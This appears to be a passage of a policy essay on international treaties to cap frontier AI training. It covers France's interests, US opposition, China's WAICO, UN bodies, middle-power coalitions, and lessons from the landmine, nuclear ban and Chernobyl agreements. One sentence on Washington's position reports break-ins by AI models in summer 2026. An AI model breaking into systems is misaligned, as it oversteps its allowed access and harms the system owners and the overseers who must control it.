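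The level of the cap could decide which of these concerns prevails. Mistral's planned computing power would reach the draft treaty's cap in about five hours. If the cap were 10²⁶ operations, the same computers would take about three weeks to reach it, so Mistral could go on training much larger models, while companies with several gigawatts would reach the limit within days. France would gain a great deal and lose little from this higher cap, as it hoped to do from the limit on battleships in 1922, but the United States and China would have less reason to accept it.

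France also seems to care who writes the rules. The AI commission attacked the American reporting order much as French officials had attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France has been far more comfortable with texts it helped to write, and in 2026 it convened the Security Council and called for a new organisation itself. A treaty that Washington and Beijing drafted alone would be poorly received in Paris at first, even if its limits suited Mistral.

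## Agreements that begin without the United States

France would dislike a treaty that the United States and China wrote alone, but the United States does not currently want one. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed international regulation "or anything to control or stifle SI", adding that "we won't allow that to happen" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He uses "SI", short for superintelligence, to mean AI in general. His last remark suggests that the United States might also resist rules that other countries make among themselves.

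In the same speech Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed careful management. So far he has left most of that management to the companies. On 29 September he and the heads of six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

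### What could change in Washington

A serious accident might change the American position, but the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 led only to the voluntary accord. The United States might be more likely to change its position if it fell behind China, since a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to stop it. Trump could also make a deal with Xi alone, building on the "joint guardrails" he claims to have agreed. Otherwise, the next opportunity comes when a new president takes office in January 2029.

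To ratify a treaty, a U.S. president would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so it would need votes from both parties. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but the nuclear test ban treaty got only 48 votes in 1999.

The president could instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as President Richard Nixon did in 1972 with a five-year limit on Soviet and American missile launchers. Ending Senate debate on such legislation usually takes 60 votes. A president can also make an agreement without Congress, but the next president can drop it. Senate consent offers little protection against withdrawal either. In 2019, Trump left a treaty on medium-range missiles without asking the Senate, which had approved it in 1988.

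### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), without waiting for the United States. The list of signatories below comes from Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. Supercar Blondie is a car and technology site and an unusual source for treaty membership, but its list fits the regional breakdown in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

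| Region | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Africa (10) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Asia (12) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America (4) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |

Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories. The 34 countries named here do not include France or any other EU member, although China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), invites every country to join.

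Britain, Japan and India are also missing. All three belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for AI. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who sees WAICO as China's answer to that group.

WAICO appears to have no power to restrict anyone. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its purpose as promoting cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The Russian business site Klerk.ru lists its functions, which include exchanging technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. The list does not include inspections, limits on training or penalties. Kazakhstan's summary of the draft agreement adds common standards, but only for civilian AI, so WAICO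 would also exclude the military systems that worry governments most.

China's legislature approved ratification of the treaty creating WAICO on 6 November, less than four months after the signing. The same legislature has had the nuclear test ban treaty before it for about 25 years without ratifying it. China can evidently ratify quickly when a treaty does not restrict it and creates an organisation that China will host. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called China the first country to ratify and said WAICO would focus on building AI skills in poorer countries.

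Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, but Russia's own decree took effect that day, so the date may apply only to Russia.

WAICO could acquire stronger powers later. The IAEA began in 1957, largely to spread civilian nuclear technology, and became the inspector for the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than a decade later. But the IAEA's founding statute already provided for inspections, and both superpowers were members from the start. China, which founded and hosts WAICO, is its only member with frontier AI to inspect. The other members would have to ask China, their main source of AI assistance, to accept limits that the United States had not accepted.

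### The United Nations and Macron's organisation

The United Nations has set up two bodies on AI that include nearly every country. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Each year, the panel's 40 experts summarise research on the risks and benefits of non-military AI, but they may not tell governments which policies to adopt. Governments, companies and others then meet in the dialogue, which cannot make binding rules.

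The United States opposed even this. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China supports both bodies. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026), Sun Xiaobo, the AI coordinator at China's Foreign Ministry, calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and describes WAICO as one of the country's contributions.

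The panel could still help with a treaty. Governments that disagree about the danger will find it hard to agree on a cap, and a panel with members from rival countries could narrow that disagreement. Its reports could also make it easier for a government to justify changing its mind. But the panel relies on companies and governments to tell it about unreleased models, and can't force them to.

The international organisation that Macron proposed in September has no charter yet. The United States could veto any attempt to have the UN Security Council give it power over every country. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could vote to open treaty negotiations, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. Macron would also have to explain why the world needs his organisation as well as WAICO. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's founding and called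 it a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). France would probably not want to join WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, and China has little reason to give it up.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Macron has rejected the idea that the United States and China should dominate AI between them (Patel, 2026, *Macron rejects US-China AI duopoly, urges global cooperation instead*). Other middle powers might agree, but they could act on that view in opposite ways.

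One proposal, Martin Tisné's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (Grand Continent, 2026), calls on countries such as France, Germany, India, Nigeria and Morocco to develop a shared set of open models, data and tools that no single company or government controls. Tisné argues that only the United States and China could hope to own every layer, from chips to applications, and that other countries should stop trying. His plan does not restrict frontier AI. It is much closer to French policy than a freeze is, because it promises independence without requiring Mistral to stop developing models.

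The other option is to restrict AI. In 2025 researchers linked to ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposed that middle powers form a coalition against superintelligence without waiting for the countries that lead in AI. Members would first ban dangerous AI research at home and monitor one another. They would then impose export controls and import tariffs on countries that stayed outside, hoping to reach a tipping point, like the Montreal Protocol's, at which one of the superpowers would prefer to join. Unlike in the Montreal Protocol, though, the countries starting the coalition would be much weaker than the ones they want to attract.

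*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar bargain but starts with the countries that make advanced chips, including the United States and China. They would create an agency modelled on the IAEA, and owners of AI hardware would report to it how much computation they used. Members would get technical help, while non-members would lose access to high-end chips. These incentives suit a country that needs to import chips, but they are much weaker for the United States, where Nvidia designs the best ones.

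Trade pressure on the United States would be expensive for the countries applying it. Canada has long sent around three-quarters of its goods exports there, so it would risk far more of its economy in a trade fight over AI than the United States would. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe also rely on the United States for their defence. A coalition would have to survive American offers to individual members, such as lower tariffs for the first to leave.

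### The landmine treaty

Middle powers have made a treaty without the strongest military powers before. In 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines. The resulting treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines. It opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997 and entered into force in 1999, after 40 ratifications.

The United States wanted an exception to the landmine ban for the Korean peninsula, where mines help protect South Korea from an invasion. The other negotiators refused, so it stayed out. China, Russia, India and Pakistan also stayed out. China considered mines necessary to defend its long land borders. France had stopped exporting mines in 1993 and making them in 1995, so it had already largely decided to do without them when it signed on the first day.

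The ban on anti-personnel mines seems to have affected some countries that did not join it. More than 50 countries once made these mines, but the number fell to about a dozen, and legal trade almost stopped. China did not join the ban but ended its exports and destroyed many old mines, partly to comply with a weaker treaty it had joined. In 2014 President Barack Obama limited American use of the mines to Korea.

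The Mine Ban Treaty's effect on the United States did not last. Trump lifted Obama's limits on anti-personnel mines in 2020, Biden restored them in 2022, and in 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine, where Russia has used them on a huge scale since 2022. It is also hard to know how much of the earlier restraint was due to the treaty, because the United States had banned mine exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed.

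Five countries that border Russia left the Ottawa Treaty, which bans antipersonnel mines, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026, all after giving the required six months' notice. Their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was free to use. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country at war must remain a member until the war ends. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not provide for.

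An AI coalition could lose members the way the Ottawa landmine treaty did. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states tolerated Russia's absence from that treaty for years, then left when the threat from Russia became urgent. Under an AI cap, the outsiders' advantage would grow every month. If they quadrupled the computation in their largest training run each year, that run would be 64 times as large after three years as when the coalition fixed its cap. A French government would then face the argument that Finland's did, that it should not give up a capability that a rival outside the treaty can still use.

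### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes further than the landmine treaty but has achieved less. The UN General Assembly opened the negotiations by majority vote, and in July 2017, 122 countries adopted the text, which bans possessing nuclear weapons as well as using them. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 members, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries took part in the talks or has joined since.

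France voted against negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. On the day the treaty was adopted, France, the United States and Britain declared that they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They argued that the ban had been drawn up without regard to the security situation and was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years.

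China abstained in the vote to open talks on a nuclear weapons ban and did not attend them. It argued that disarmament must proceed step by step, without reducing any country's security. In 2018 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty issued a joint statement against the ban. They said it could undermine that treaty and rejected any claim that it created customary law binding on them.

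China's refusal is the more revealing of the two because Beijing had called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons for more than fifty years, then stayed away when most of the world negotiated one. That is good reason for caution about China's current calls for global AI governance. Beijing may favor the idea partly because the United States is certain to reject it.

Since the ban, some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed country has disarmed because of it.

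### Slowing a leader from outside

A cap on frontier AI would do almost no good without the United States, which leads the field, because it would not cover the most dangerous systems. A mine ban, by contrast, prevents some injuries even if only half the world joins, because its members lay fewer mines. France, Canada and Japan could comply fully with an AI cap without delaying superintelligence. If China joined them, American companies might feel less pressure to hurry, but they could also use the time to extend their lead, which China would be unlikely to accept.

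A ban might create a norm that embarrasses outsiders into giving up a narrow use of AI that the leading country hardly wants anyway, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The norm is unlikely to stop companies from training models that earn them billions, and Trump has promised to resist it. Supporters could cite the landmine treaty as evidence that a norm eventually changes outsiders' conduct. It offers some support, but mines were cheap, old and of limited value to an army with better weapons. Nuclear weapons are a fairer comparison for frontier AI, and the nuclear ban has not changed the conduct of the countries that have them.

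Market access is a more practical form of pressure. The EU's AI Act already applies to American companies that sell models in Europe. But if the coalition only banned models trained above its cap, an American company could sell older models to coalition members and continue frontier work for customers elsewhere. To slow that work, members would have to ban all products from any company that exceeded the cap anywhere.

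An invented example shows how large the market would have to be. Suppose a company earns a share *s* of its revenue in the coalition. If it stops frontier work, its revenue stays the same. If it continues, it loses *s*, but the rest of its revenue grows by a fraction *g*. Continuing pays if

(1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) > 1, or *g* > *s* / (1 − *s*).

| Share of revenue from the coalition | Growth elsewhere that makes it worth continuing |
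|---|---|
| 20% | More than 25% |
| 33% | More than 50% |
| 50% | More than 100% |
| 60% | More than 150% |

A coalition with a fifth of the market could deter only a company that expected little from its next models. China would add less to this pressure than its size suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. The example also leaves out investors, who pay for growth they expect years from now, and the US government, which could compensate the companies or retaliate. The June 2026 cut-off gave France some idea of what retaliation might look like.

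Restricting access to equipment would put more pressure on the United States than restricting access to customers. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all joined, the coalition would control most of the world's advanced lithography, chip production and fast memory. It could slow the growth of American computing power, although the chips already in American data centres would keep running. This is the only version of the plan that could slow the frontier directly, but its members would also be the most exposed to American retaliation. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American protection, and ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources made in California, which Washington could withhold. These governments might take the risk if they believed that superintelligence threatened their survival, but there is little sign yet that they do.

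The pressure would also weaken over time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. It suggests that governments might do better to steer AI towards forms that favour defenders over attackers. A middle power could support this work without American consent, but nobody yet knows whether the work can shift the balance far enough towards defenders.

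A third argument for starting early is that governments could have a text ready when a crisis changes Washington's mind. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends building the means of restraint now, without halting development, because clear evidence of danger may arrive too late. Its first steps include having the United States and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are.

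The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 supports this argument. The Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing for two days. By September, governments had negotiated two conventions, one requiring countries to report such accidents quickly and one on emergency assistance. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all signed that month, and the reporting convention was in force by the end of October. Negotiators could work so fast partly because IAEA experts had written guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident. Governments had been unwilling to turn those guidelines into binding rules until then.

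The Chernobyl conventions required far less than a freeze would, since no country had to close a reactor. An AI accident might well lead to a similar duty to report accidents, without restricting training. A prepared text for a cap would also need tested inspection methods, which a coalition could develop by first opening its own data centres to inspectors. Middle powers could do this at little cost and without capping anything. The trials would be more useful if American and Chinese engineers took part, even unofficially, because their governments would have to trust the results.
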